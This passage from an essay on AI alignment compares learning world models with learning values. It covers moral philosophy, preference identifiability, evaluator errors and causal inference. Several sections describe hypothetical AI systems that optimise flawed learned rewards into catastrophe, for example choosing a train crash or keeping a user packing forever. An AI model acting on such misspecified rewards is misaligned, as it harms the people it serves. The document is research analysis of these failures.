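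Railton then extends the idea to morality. An act or practice is right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it with full information and with everyone's interests counting equally. A society that discounts one group's interests builds up potential for unrest, which may appear as alienation, low morale, weakening authority or open revolt. This can happen while everyone, including the neglected group, still believes the society is just, so beliefs about justice can't be the whole explanation. The unrest puts pressure on the society to give the group's interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

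The theory also predicts which moral norms should be soundest. Rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking should settle early, because almost anyone can commit or suffer these wrongs. Norms about slavery, caste and the position of women should lag, because one side has most of the power. History roughly fits this pattern, although Railton calls the account "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded".

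This feedback is certainly slower and noisier than a forecaster's loss. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be scored tomorrow, while plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years. Repression can keep the signal from appearing, and so can an upbringing that teaches people to expect little. It is still feedback, though, and parts of science have to rely on feedback that is just as slow and noisy.

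A more serious difference is that unrest depends on how much trouble the injured group can cause, whereas log loss depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Children and future generations cannot strike or riot, so a society could neglect them badly and get no signal unless other people took up their cause. Unrest can also push a society in the wrong direction, because groups mobilise to defend unjust privileges, as the slaveholding states of the American South did when they went to war to preserve slavery.

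Someone also has to interpret unrest as a sign of moral error. A king who wants to keep his throne learns from a peasant revolt that neglecting peasants is dangerous. This corrects his world model, and he could respond with land reform or a larger army. To conclude that the neglect was wrong, he also needs the premise that everyone's interests count equally, which no revolt tests. Railton offers this premise as part of a proposed definition, to be judged by how useful it is in explaining and evaluating conduct.

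Railton could fairly reply that accuracy is in a similar position. A bad forecast is a failure only for someone who wants good ones, and reason alone does not require anyone to want them. But accurate forecasts help with nearly every aim, while counting everyone's interests equally helps with only some.

Railton borrows Hume's example of the "sensible knave", who understands justice perfectly well. The knave can tell just people from those who only appear just, and he uses the distinction when planning whom to cheat.

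### Reflection and idealised preferences

Other philosophers look for the standard of correctness in reflection. In the method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Giving up "always save the five" after thinking about Room 306 is one such adjustment. Some philosophers think we use reflection to discover moral truths that hold independently of it, while constructivists think the result of reflection is what makes a moral claim true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a simple version of constructivism, in which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure of reflection would settle on if it started from people's actual moral views and had full information. Standards based on idealised preferences, such as what a fully informed Lonnie would want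 for himself, work similarly.

A conflict between a principle and a judgement is one possible sign of moral error, since at least one of them must be given up. But the conflict alone doesn't establish which, and a determined utilitarian can keep the principle and dismiss the horror at Room 306 as a bias. Physicists face the same choice when a theory and an observation disagree, but they can build a different instrument to check the observation. Moral reasoners can mostly consult only more moral judgements, either their own or those of people with a similar upbringing. Someone whose principles and judgements never conflict doesn't get even this sign of error, however bad both are.

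Changes of mind provide a better test. Lonnie would stop craving milk if someone told him what it would do to him. We could ask a system to predict what people will want after learning certain facts, then teach them the facts and check the predictions. A developer could score these with log loss, like any other predictions with ground truth.

The difficulty is getting from a few facts to full information. Railton notes that a series of small changes in belief leads to the fully informed self only if the order of learning makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Informing people, or even asking them what they want, can also change their preferences. If two groups learned the same facts in different orders and ended up wanting different things, there might be no single set of idealised preferences for a system to get right. Researchers could test this with a dozen facts,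 but never with all of them. On these views, then, which values are right is a factual question about human psychology, but nobody will observe the full answer.

### If human moral judgement is unreliable

Reflection starts from the moral judgements people already have, and evolution may have given us bad ones. Dale and Saad introduce this worry with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species is native there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection worked like the pill, shaping our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

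This argument applies the asymmetry between beliefs and values to natural selection instead of a training algorithm. Ancestors who misjudged the distance to a leopard tended to leave fewer descendants, which gives us some reason to trust our eyes. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no similar reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. Critics reply that such reasoning would discredit too many other beliefs, and Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial".

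The most ambitious version of the argument counts against all our values and would leave AI alignment without a target. Developers could not avoid this problem by telling a system to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Narrower arguments apply only to particular values, such as egoism, retribution or the preference for our own species. They are more plausible, and more useful because they leave us other judgements we can use to make corrections.

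Evidence can still matter when the target is human preferences, because people may want a system to consider evidence about where their values came from. It can also matter under constructivism. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief after fully informed reflection because of some fact about human evolution. For a constructivist, evidence for that fact is then evidence against the moral belief. Dale and Saad present this as a difficulty for constructivists, but it also means that a finding in biology could correct a moral claim.

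A capable AI system might read a debunking argument and change its values. Deleting such arguments from its training data probably wouldn't prevent this, since their premises appear throughout biology and philosophy, and removing the reasoning behind them could damage the system's world model. A system trained to accept every such argument might discard too many of its values. After learning that favouring one's own species comes from tribal instincts, it could conclude the same about caring for friends and family. It would also know that people had deliberately shaped its own values, which closely resembles the story of the pill. Developers couldn't simply train it on the right responses either, because experts disagree about what those are.

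A bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, but a good response will not make a dangerous system safe. Dale and Saad therefore want systems to err toward changing their values too little, and to let human overseers correct them. The same advice would make no sense for empirical evidence, such as evidence that a bridge is weak. However, a system this cautious about its values will keep acting on a mistaken one until its overseers notice, and they may share the mistake.

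### What each view implies for the asymmetry

Moderate nihilism, as Harman calls it, holds that there are no moral facts and that moral judgements express feelings or give commands. Observation therefore cannot show that a moral judgement is mistaken. On this view, "getting values right" can only mean matching the attitudes of some chosen group of people. A system can get feedback on how well it matches them, but no fact would show that the developers had chosen the wrong group.

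Naturalists such as Sturgeon and Railton treat the difference between knowing moral facts and knowing other facts as one of degree. On their view, moral facts have effects on history and on people's lives, so a good enough world model would include them, though power distorts the evidence. The model's moral conclusions might even contradict those of its designers, because correcting a system towards the moral facts is not the same as correcting it towards what its designers intended.

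The gap is widest for realists who think that moral facts exist but have no causal influence on anything. On this view, moral questions have right answers that observation can't reveal, so people have to find them by reasoning, as in mathematics. Debunking arguments threaten this view more than any other.

For constructivists and defenders of idealised preferences, knowing the right values means predicting what people would judge or prefer under ideal conditions, with very little ground truth to check the predictions against. The gap in difficulty between values and world models would shrink if people's informed judgements converged, and experiments could begin to test whether they do.

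These four positions mostly concern knowledge. The asymmetry in motivation would disappear only if moral facts gave every rational agent a reason to act on them, whatever it wanted, and if agents who reasoned well enough always acted on such reasons. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant defend something like this. If they are right, greater intelligence would correct values as well as beliefs, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Railton, following Hume, doubts that reason has this power. If it doesn't, a system could know everything about right and wrong and, like Knave, have no motivation to act on it.

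## Mathematical results on learning predictions and learning preferences

The arguments so far don't settle how much evidence it takes to replace a false picture of the world with a true one, or whether any amount of evidence about people's behaviour can reveal what they want. Mathematicians have proved fairly exact answers for idealised learners. Most of these results suggest that learning to predict is easier than learning preferences, but one standard result about the effects of errors suggests the opposite.

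### What ignorance costs a forecaster

A forecaster has 1,000 hypotheses about a sequence of events. One hypothesis is true, but the forecaster has no idea which, so they give each a prior weight of 1/1,000. The forecaster's probability for any whole sequence is then the weighted average of that sequence's probabilities under the hypotheses. Statisticians call this average a Bayesian mixture.

The mixture can never do much worse than the true hypothesis, and the proof is short. The average is a sum of 1,000 terms, none of them negative, and one of them is 1/1,000 of the true hypothesis's probability. The sum must be at least as large as that one term, a property that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a limit on loss:

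total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the true hypothesis + log(1/prior weight)

In base 2, the last term is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, where one bit is the loss from giving a 50% chance to something that then happens. So not knowing the truth at the start adds at most 10 bits to the forecaster's total loss, however long the sequence runs. Starting with a million hypotheses would raise this limit to only about 20 bits.

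The mechanism is easiest to see with yes/no events and hypotheses that predict every event with certainty. The forecaster predicts the answer with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the surviving hypotheses. Starting from 1,000 hypotheses, ten mistakes would leave fewer than one, so the forecaster makes at most nine. When the hypotheses only give probabilities, a bad one loses weight gradually. The forecasts still converge on the true probabilities, because the expected gaps between the two, suitably measured, have a finite total over an infinite sequence. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that this total is also small with high probability, not only on average.

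Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, extended the idea to a mixture of every computer program that could produce the sequence. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so log(1/weight) is roughly the program's length in bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound on the mixture's prediction errors. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the mixture makes at most about 1,400 errors, even if the sequence never ends. No one has to specify in advance whether the sequence records eclipses or English sentences.

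These guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only a 60% or 70% chance of heads. The mixture will settle on 60% and keep losing about 29 bits more than the truth for every thousand flips. Dominance still ensures that the mixture does nearly as well as the best available hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor.

Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable hypothesis, which makes the first limit mild, but no computer can run it. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains that programs can converge to its forecasts only with unlimited computing time. The theorem therefore shows that the observations contain enough information to correct a false hypothesis, but not that a neural network will extract that information.

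The guarantee also covers only what the forecaster observes. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every observation, their relative weights never change, even if the hypotheses disagree about what produced the observations, as two causal models of the same records can.

The proof also applies if the sequence records one shopper's purchases instead of the weather, so the mixture would learn to predict those purchases under the same conditions. The difficulty starts when we try to infer the preferences behind them.

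### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. The usual set-up has an environment with a set of states, a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state), and a reward function (which gives a number for each step). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The learner sees the policy and has to find the reward function.

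Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward function for which an observed policy is the best possible. If a* is the observed action and a is any alternative, the rewards R must satisfy

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_a lists the probabilities of reaching each state after action a, and the inverse matrix converts immediate rewards into long-run totals. The condition means that switching to another action for one step never improves the expected total. It is a set of linear inequalities, so a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies it. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), because all actions then have the same expected total.

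Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves. One example is potential shaping, which in effect adds reward when an agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over any long trajectory these changes cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

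Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a man has a trolley with a bad wheel. When he pushes it, it rolls to the door half the time and to the window the other half. He is equally happy with either, and each gives him a reward of 1. Rewards of 2 for the door and 0 for the window have the same average, and so do rewards of 100 and −98. Nobody can tell these reward functions apart by watching when he decides to push. If someone then repairs the wheel so that the trolley always goes to the window, the learner's estimate of the reward for pushing becomes 1, 0 or −98, depending on which function it inferred.

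Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the data leave this freedom, the learned reward for any action whose effects have changed could take any value. The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do here.

Asking people to compare outcomes removes more of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that, in the best case, unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, including comparisons with nothing happening, determine the reward for every possible step. This requires people to make mistakes, and to make them more often when two options are close, because their error rate then shows how far apart the options are. In a reward model, for example, a 73% preference corresponds to a lead of one point. If people always picked the better option, their answers would reveal only the order of the options. That isn't enough once chance is involved,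 because knowing that a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water doesn't tell us whether they would swap a coffee for a coin toss between tea and water.

Even these comparisons leave out steps that were impossible at the time. If a new technology later makes such a step possible, the learned reward for that step is a guess.

Watching people in several environments helps too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about agents' preferences if the agents choose with a particular kind of randomness. But all these results assume that the learner knows how preferences turn into behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this relationship is very complex in people.

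### A planner for every reward

A man bets on horses every Saturday and steadily loses money. He may want money and be bad at picking horses, he may want to lose money and be good at it, or he may want nothing in particular and bet from habit. All three explanations predict the same bets next Saturday.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A learner observes the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π.

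This alone isn't very worrying. Any finite set of observations also fits endless hypotheses about the weather, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually deals with the silly ones. Solomonoff's mixture relies on exactly that preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it fails here, because some of the silliest pairs are among the simplest:

- A planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The gambler wants nothing.
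- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The gambler wants to make precisely these bets and is perfectly rational.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1. The gambler hates making these bets and is perfectly irrational.

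The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each pair on the list is π with a few extra lines of code.

Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it also gives a pair that fits the same behavior as the true pair. For example, a man who wants money and mostly fails to get it could instead be described as wanting to be poor and mostly succeeding. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

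Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the true pair is more complicated than the pairs on the list because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these shoppers has to include that difference, but an account on which they wanted to pay exactly what they paid can leave it out. The argument also holds only if the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived one could give the true pair a very short name.

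More data does not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner can predict the person perfectly, and watching the person in many more environments need not narrow the choice. Asking the gambler what he wants doesn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour that the learner has to explain with a planner. Without further assumptions, any policy the system adopts is at least half as bad as the worst case under some possible reward function.

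Solomonoff's forecaster can start with absurd hypotheses because those that make wrong predictions lose their weight. The absurd accounts of the gambler, by contrast, make no wrong predictions. They matter only when a system has to do something other than imitate him, such as manage his money. It should stop the bets if he wants to be rich and place larger ones if he wants to be poor.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because hardly anyone would try to infer preferences without assumptions. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not derive from observation, for example that gamblers usually want money. A language model can learn these assumptions from human writing, as facts about how people judge one another, and could then infer what the gambler probably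 wants. That fits Barnett's evidence about GPT-4. But developers still have to decide to treat these shared judgements as the correct way to divide behaviour into aims and mistakes, and the division varies between cultures and even within one person.

### When the evaluator misreads the answer

The people who judge an AI system's work are a special case, because developers may know a lot about what those people believe. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they mistook this for a grasp. A learner that takes this approval at face value concludes that the evaluators want the hand in front of the ball, but one that knows about their mistake can conclude that they want the ball grasped.

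In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out the limits of this correction. They assume that an evaluator gives each feature in a list a fixed weight and scores an output by adding up the weights of the features that seem to be present. If the learner knows the features and what the evaluator believed about each output, it can find the weights by solving equations.

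Their example is a child called Alice, who rates four stories.

| What the story contains | Alice's rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking and a moral lesson | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson | 1 |
| Scariness and a moral lesson | 0 |
| Three times as much non-linear storytelling, and twice as much moral lesson | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings together give a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much Alice will like any story, provided that she cares only about these four features and their effects add together.

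The method fails when the evaluator never notices a feature. Suppose people rate computer code and overlook the only security flaw in the sample. Their ratings would be the same whether they hated such flaws, didn't mind them or loved them, so a learner might reward flaws. Lang and Forré show that adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does spot a flaw is enough to recover the weight the evaluator gives to flaws, even if the first flaw still goes unnoticed. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the evaluator perceives can be added and subtracted to give every combination that could really occur.

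This weakens the claim that a signal containing mistakes can't teach the intended values, since mistakes do no lasting damage if the learner can predict them. It also makes part of learning values a matter of learning a world model, because what evaluators believe is a fact about the world, though one that nobody observes directly. Lang and Forré show that the learner can manage without the exact belief model if it has a broader one that includes every possibility the exact one allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this broader model from the internal features of large AI models, but this is still only a proposal.

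### Different beliefs, same choices

Evaluators' beliefs matter so much because their choices reflect both their beliefs and their values. Suppose Ruth and Omar are betting on tomorrow's weather. Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and an extra pound is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Omar thinks the chance of rain is only 25%. He sells ice cream and earns little on wet days, so an extra pound is worth three times as much to him if it rains.

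| | Chance of rain | Worth of £1 if it rains | Chance it stays dry | Worth of £1 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Omar | 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 4/3 |

A bet that pays £x if it rains is worth the chance of rain, times the value of a pound in the rain, times x. For Ruth that is 0.5 × 2 × x, and for Omar it is 0.25 × 4 × x, so the bet is worth x to both. A bet that pays £y if it stays dry is likewise worth y to both. Ruth and Omar will therefore make the same choice between any two bets on the weather, and an observer could not tell them apart even after seeing a million of their choices.

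Paying them for accurate forecasts doesn't help either. If each receives a log score in pounds, each will want to maximise ln q + ln(1−q), where q is the stated chance of rain. This is largest at q = 0.5, so Omar, who believes the chance is 25%, will say 50%. A proper scoring rule elicits honest forecasts only from people who value a point the same whatever happens.

The difference matters when an assistant with better information chooses for them. Suppose the assistant has an excellent forecast, which puts the chance of rain at 25%, and must choose for each of them between £10 if it rains and £6 if it stays dry. Ruth and Omar would both take the £10 themselves. Under the assistant's forecast, Ruth's options are worth 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 5 and 0.75 × 2 × 6 = 9, so the assistant should choose the £6 for her. Omar already believed the chance was 25%, so it should still choose the £10 for him. An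 assistant that has only their past bets can't tell which of them it is choosing for.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which another Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

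Choices don't identify a person's beliefs any better than they identify values. But a system can learn the real chance of rain without separating the two, because weather records exist independently of anyone's bets. There is no such record of what a pound is worth to Omar on a wet day. A system could work out that value from his bets if it assumed that people's beliefs roughly follow the weather records, which is one way a better world model makes values easier to learn. Another way to tell Ruth and Omar apart would be to give them the facts and see whether their choices change, much as learning about dehydration would have changed Lonnie's mind about milk.

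### The price of a small error

Something can be harder to learn without small errors in it doing more damage. If a policy receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, its total discounted reward is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

If each estimated reward is off by at most 0.01, the estimated total is off by at most 0.01 × 100, or 1 point out of 100.

Now suppose the rewards are exactly right but the predictions of what happens next are slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every next state. A distance of 0.01 means that the model assigns half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states. For example, a machine might earn 1 at every step and never fail, while a model with this error gives it a 0.5% chance of breaking down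 permanently at each step. Under the model, the machine's total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67, but the true total is 100.

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage to 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²), or 49.5 points. The largest possible damage is about 33 points, which the machine reaches. This is because the predicted and true histories have at most a 0.5% chance of separating at each step, and can differ by at most 1 point per step after that.

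So a prediction error of 0.01 can do about 33 times as much damage as a reward error of 0.01, because reward errors only add up, while a wrong prediction can put the system in the wrong state for every later step. The difference is smaller over shorter periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.43 points out of 10 for the prediction error and 0.1 for the reward error.

This is the strongest mathematical support for the view that world models are more demanding than values. But it concerns sensitivity to error and doesn't show that an accuracy of 0.01 is equally hard to reach in both cases. It also makes the very strong assumption that the reward is accurate everywhere, including in states nobody has visited. If that assumption held, even a system that searched all possible policies for the highest-scoring one would be fairly safe. It could overrate its chosen policy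 by at most 1 point and underrate the best policy by at most 1 point, so it would lose at most 2 points out of 100.

### Why learned rewards are not accurate everywhere

Training lowers only the average error on the cases in the data, but when a system searches hard for the option with the highest score, the damage depends on the largest overestimates among the options it can reach.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI system that controls two railway switches. Each switch can send its train straight on or make it turn, and if both trains turn, they crash.

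| Setting | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three settings out of four but will still choose the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and the system could agree with people about all but one of them and still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no setting as perfect, any test that tolerates even one mistaken setting would let through a catastrophic system. If people regard many settings as perfect, the test can be looser, because a catastrophic system would have to be wrong about every one of those as well. For worlds that vary continuously, no such test is strict enough, since a false peak in the system's values can always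 be too narrow for the test to detect.

These proofs show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the false peak in their continuous proof not particularly natural. A network that favours simple functions might rarely learn such a peak. But experiments on the over-optimisation of reward models have found that even a less contrived learned reward can fail when it is optimised hard.

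A more natural mistake is to leave something out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which Cross and colleagues build on. In the 2020 model, people value several attributes of the world, and the system's reward omits one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which optimising such a reward always ends in catastrophe. For example, when attributes compete for the same money or time, a system that gives no weight to one of them will spend everything on the rest.

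The philosopher Sven Neth has objected that a simplified reward might include every attribute in a rougher form, rather than leave some out. Cross and colleagues therefore study systems whose rewards include everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently. A restaurant's system might be rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still choose to serve as many terrible meals as the budget allows. How bad the outcome can get depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. The system will always improve one attribute if it can do so without worsening the others, and total catastrophe requires an unusual set of options. This result is much milder than the one about omissions, and it suggests that a list of everything people care about is worth having even if the weights are rough.

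Another defence is to limit the search. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best. In the railway with 20 switches, it would choose the one disastrous setting about once in 10,000 times, while an ordinary optimiser would choose it every time. However, a quantiliser also usually misses the best setting.

### Mistaking the packing for the holiday

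The most worrying of these results concerns an error that the usual training method produces by itself. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states, which we can call ordinary days, packing and holidays. An ordinary day is worth 0. Packing is a nuisance worth −1, but it leads to a holiday worth 100, after which ordinary days resume. On any ordinary day there is a 1% chance of an opportunity to pack.

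The best plan is to take every opportunity. A full cycle then lasts 102 days on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a day. A learned reward might be right about everything except packing, which it scores at 5. Under this reward, taking every opportunity earns 105 points per cycle, or about 1.03 a day, while packing forever earns 5 a day. The system therefore keeps its owner packing forever, which earns −1 a day under the true reward, the worst result any policy can achieve.

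The error was 6 points on a scale from −1 to 100. A guarantee based on accuracy everywhere would still have held, since the loss of about 2 points a day is less than twice the error. But the guarantee would not have helped, because the best and worst achievable results are only 2 points apart. Small errors matter most when what people really want is valuable but rare.

This error is natural because people choose with the future in mind. Someone comparing two short video clips will prefer the one that ends with a packed suitcase, since a holiday comes next. The standard method assumes that the preference reflects only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns the long-run prospects of each state and treats them as that state's reward. With the numbers above and ordinary days at 0, packing would score about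 97 and the holiday 99. More data would only increase confidence in these scores. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and prospects, which can be just as harmful.

Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching promising states, but it is harmless because it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves. The learned reward includes no such subtraction, so the system has a strong incentive to stay.

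A better model of how people choose would avoid this error. To build one, developers would have to know how far ahead people were planning and what they expected to happen.

### Which assumptions favour which side

Learning to predict is clearly easier than learning preferences when the learner's hypotheses include something close to the truth, when outcomes keep arriving, and when all that matters is predicting them. Under these conditions, the total extra prediction error from not knowing the truth at the start is limited, however long the learner runs. There is no comparable guarantee for learning preferences. The same behaviour fits opposite preferences equally well without added assumptions about how people plan and what they believe.

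Preferences can be easier to learn than predictions if those assumptions are available and correct. Alice's four ratings determined everything about her taste in stories, while predicting how a story will affect the children who read it might take years of observation. If a system has a reward that is accurate everywhere and a long time to run, errors in its predictions are the greater concern. Ambiguity in preferences also does little harm if the system works in the environment where it learned them, since most of the remaining candidate preferences then lead to the same policy.

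A system that searches a million plans with an imperfect world model will tend to pick one that turns out worse than the model predicts, just as it would tend to pick one that an imperfect reward scores too highly. Carrying out the plan can expose the world model's error, as the absurd bridge simulation exposed the bad logarithm, but a crash does nothing to correct a reward that scores crashes too highly.

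## Consequences that no one observes

A forecaster learns from a mistake only if someone finds out what happened. The mathematical guarantees for prediction cover only what the forecaster observes, so they give no protection against errors about anything else. Several sorts of consequence regularly go unobserved:

- What would have followed from an action nobody took. A doctor who treats a patient never learns how that patient would have fared untreated.
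- Outcomes too distant to wait for. If a solvent causes dementia fifty years after exposure, a prediction about it made today gets no feedback until the 2070s.
- Hidden states behind sensors. A camera can produce the same picture of a diamond and of a good fake.
- Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them.

A world model can be wrong about every consequence that no one observes and still predict everything on record perfectly. More of the same data won't correct these errors, just as it wouldn't correct bad values.

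### One set of records, two explanations

Suppose half the people with some illness take a treatment. Of those who take it, 80% recover, compared with 20% of those who don't. Perhaps the treatment works. Or perhaps the illness has a mild form and a severe form, which doctors can't tell apart, and only people with the mild form feel well enough to travel to the clinic. The treatment might then do nothing, and 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases would recover with or without it.

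| | If the treatment works | If hidden severity explains everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among people who chose treatment | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among people who didn't | 20% | 20% |
| Recovery if doctors treat everyone | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery if doctors treat nobody | 20% | 50% |

If the treatment has unpleasant side effects, one model implies that everyone should be treated and the other that nobody should. Yet for each patient on record, both models predict the same chance of recovery. Both have an average log loss of 0.50 per patient, and their losses stay equal after a million patients.

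Researchers could find out which model is right by tossing a coin to decide who gets the treatment. Severity then has no influence on who is treated, and the models make different predictions. The model in which the treatment works predicts 80% against 20%, while the other predicts 50% in both groups. If the treatment doesn't work, the first model now has an average loss of 0.92 and the second has 0.69. After only 20 patients, the evidence will typically favour the second model by almost 90 to 1.

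### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers. Seeing covers what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Doing covers what would happen if someone intervened. Imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what actually occurred. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that data from one layer almost never determine the answers to every question in the layer above. Here "almost never" means that if we drew a causal system at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for any causal system, another one produces the same observations but responds differently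 to some intervention.

One of their examples shows how badly passive records can mislead. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

In this example, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to the disease, and only resistant people develop high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. Doctors were therefore giving it mainly to people who were likely to live anyway. They were right to do so, since 44% of patients survive under their current practice, more than would survive if doctors treated everyone or no one.

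An analyst could work this out without an experiment if the records included blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Among the other patients, about 2% survived with the drug and 31% without it. These comparisons are reliable because nothing else that affected survival influenced the doctors' choices. But the analyst has to know this beforehand, because the records would look the same if it were false. Bareinboim and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to combine data with causal knowledge, and much of their work is about how little of that knowledge is enough.

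Experiments show what happens when we intervene, but they usually leave open some questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half the patients recover in each arm of a trial. The treatment may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have saved half the patients and killed the other half. A larger trial of the same kind can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. The averages are enough for a health service choosing one policy for everyone, but a court deciding whether the treatment killed a particular man needs to know whether he would have survived without it.

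Recent research has started to measure these gaps. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a very short description can answer every question about passive observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Infinite passive data would not close that gap. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calculates how far one must depart from the observed history to tell apart two models that fit it equally well.

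A language model can learn about causes by passively predicting text, because the text includes reports of other people's experiments and a great deal of explicit causal knowledge. The theorem is a greater problem for a system trained on raw records, such as hospital files or sensor logs, in a field where nobody has experimented. A system that acts can run its own experiments, but it gets feedback only on the actions it tries.

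### Defendants whom judges did not release

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction from New York City records. The records include what released defendants went on to do, but jailed defendants had no chance to miss a court date, so the records have no comparable outcome for them. Researchers call such data selectively labelled, because an earlier decision determined which cases have an outcome.

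Using released defendants to estimate what similar jailed defendants would have done is risky because judges see things that the files omit. Suppose judges release young defendants mainly when their families come to the hearing, and these defendants nearly always return to court. An algorithm given only the defendants' ages and whether those released returned will predict that nearly all young defendants would return, including those whose families stayed away.

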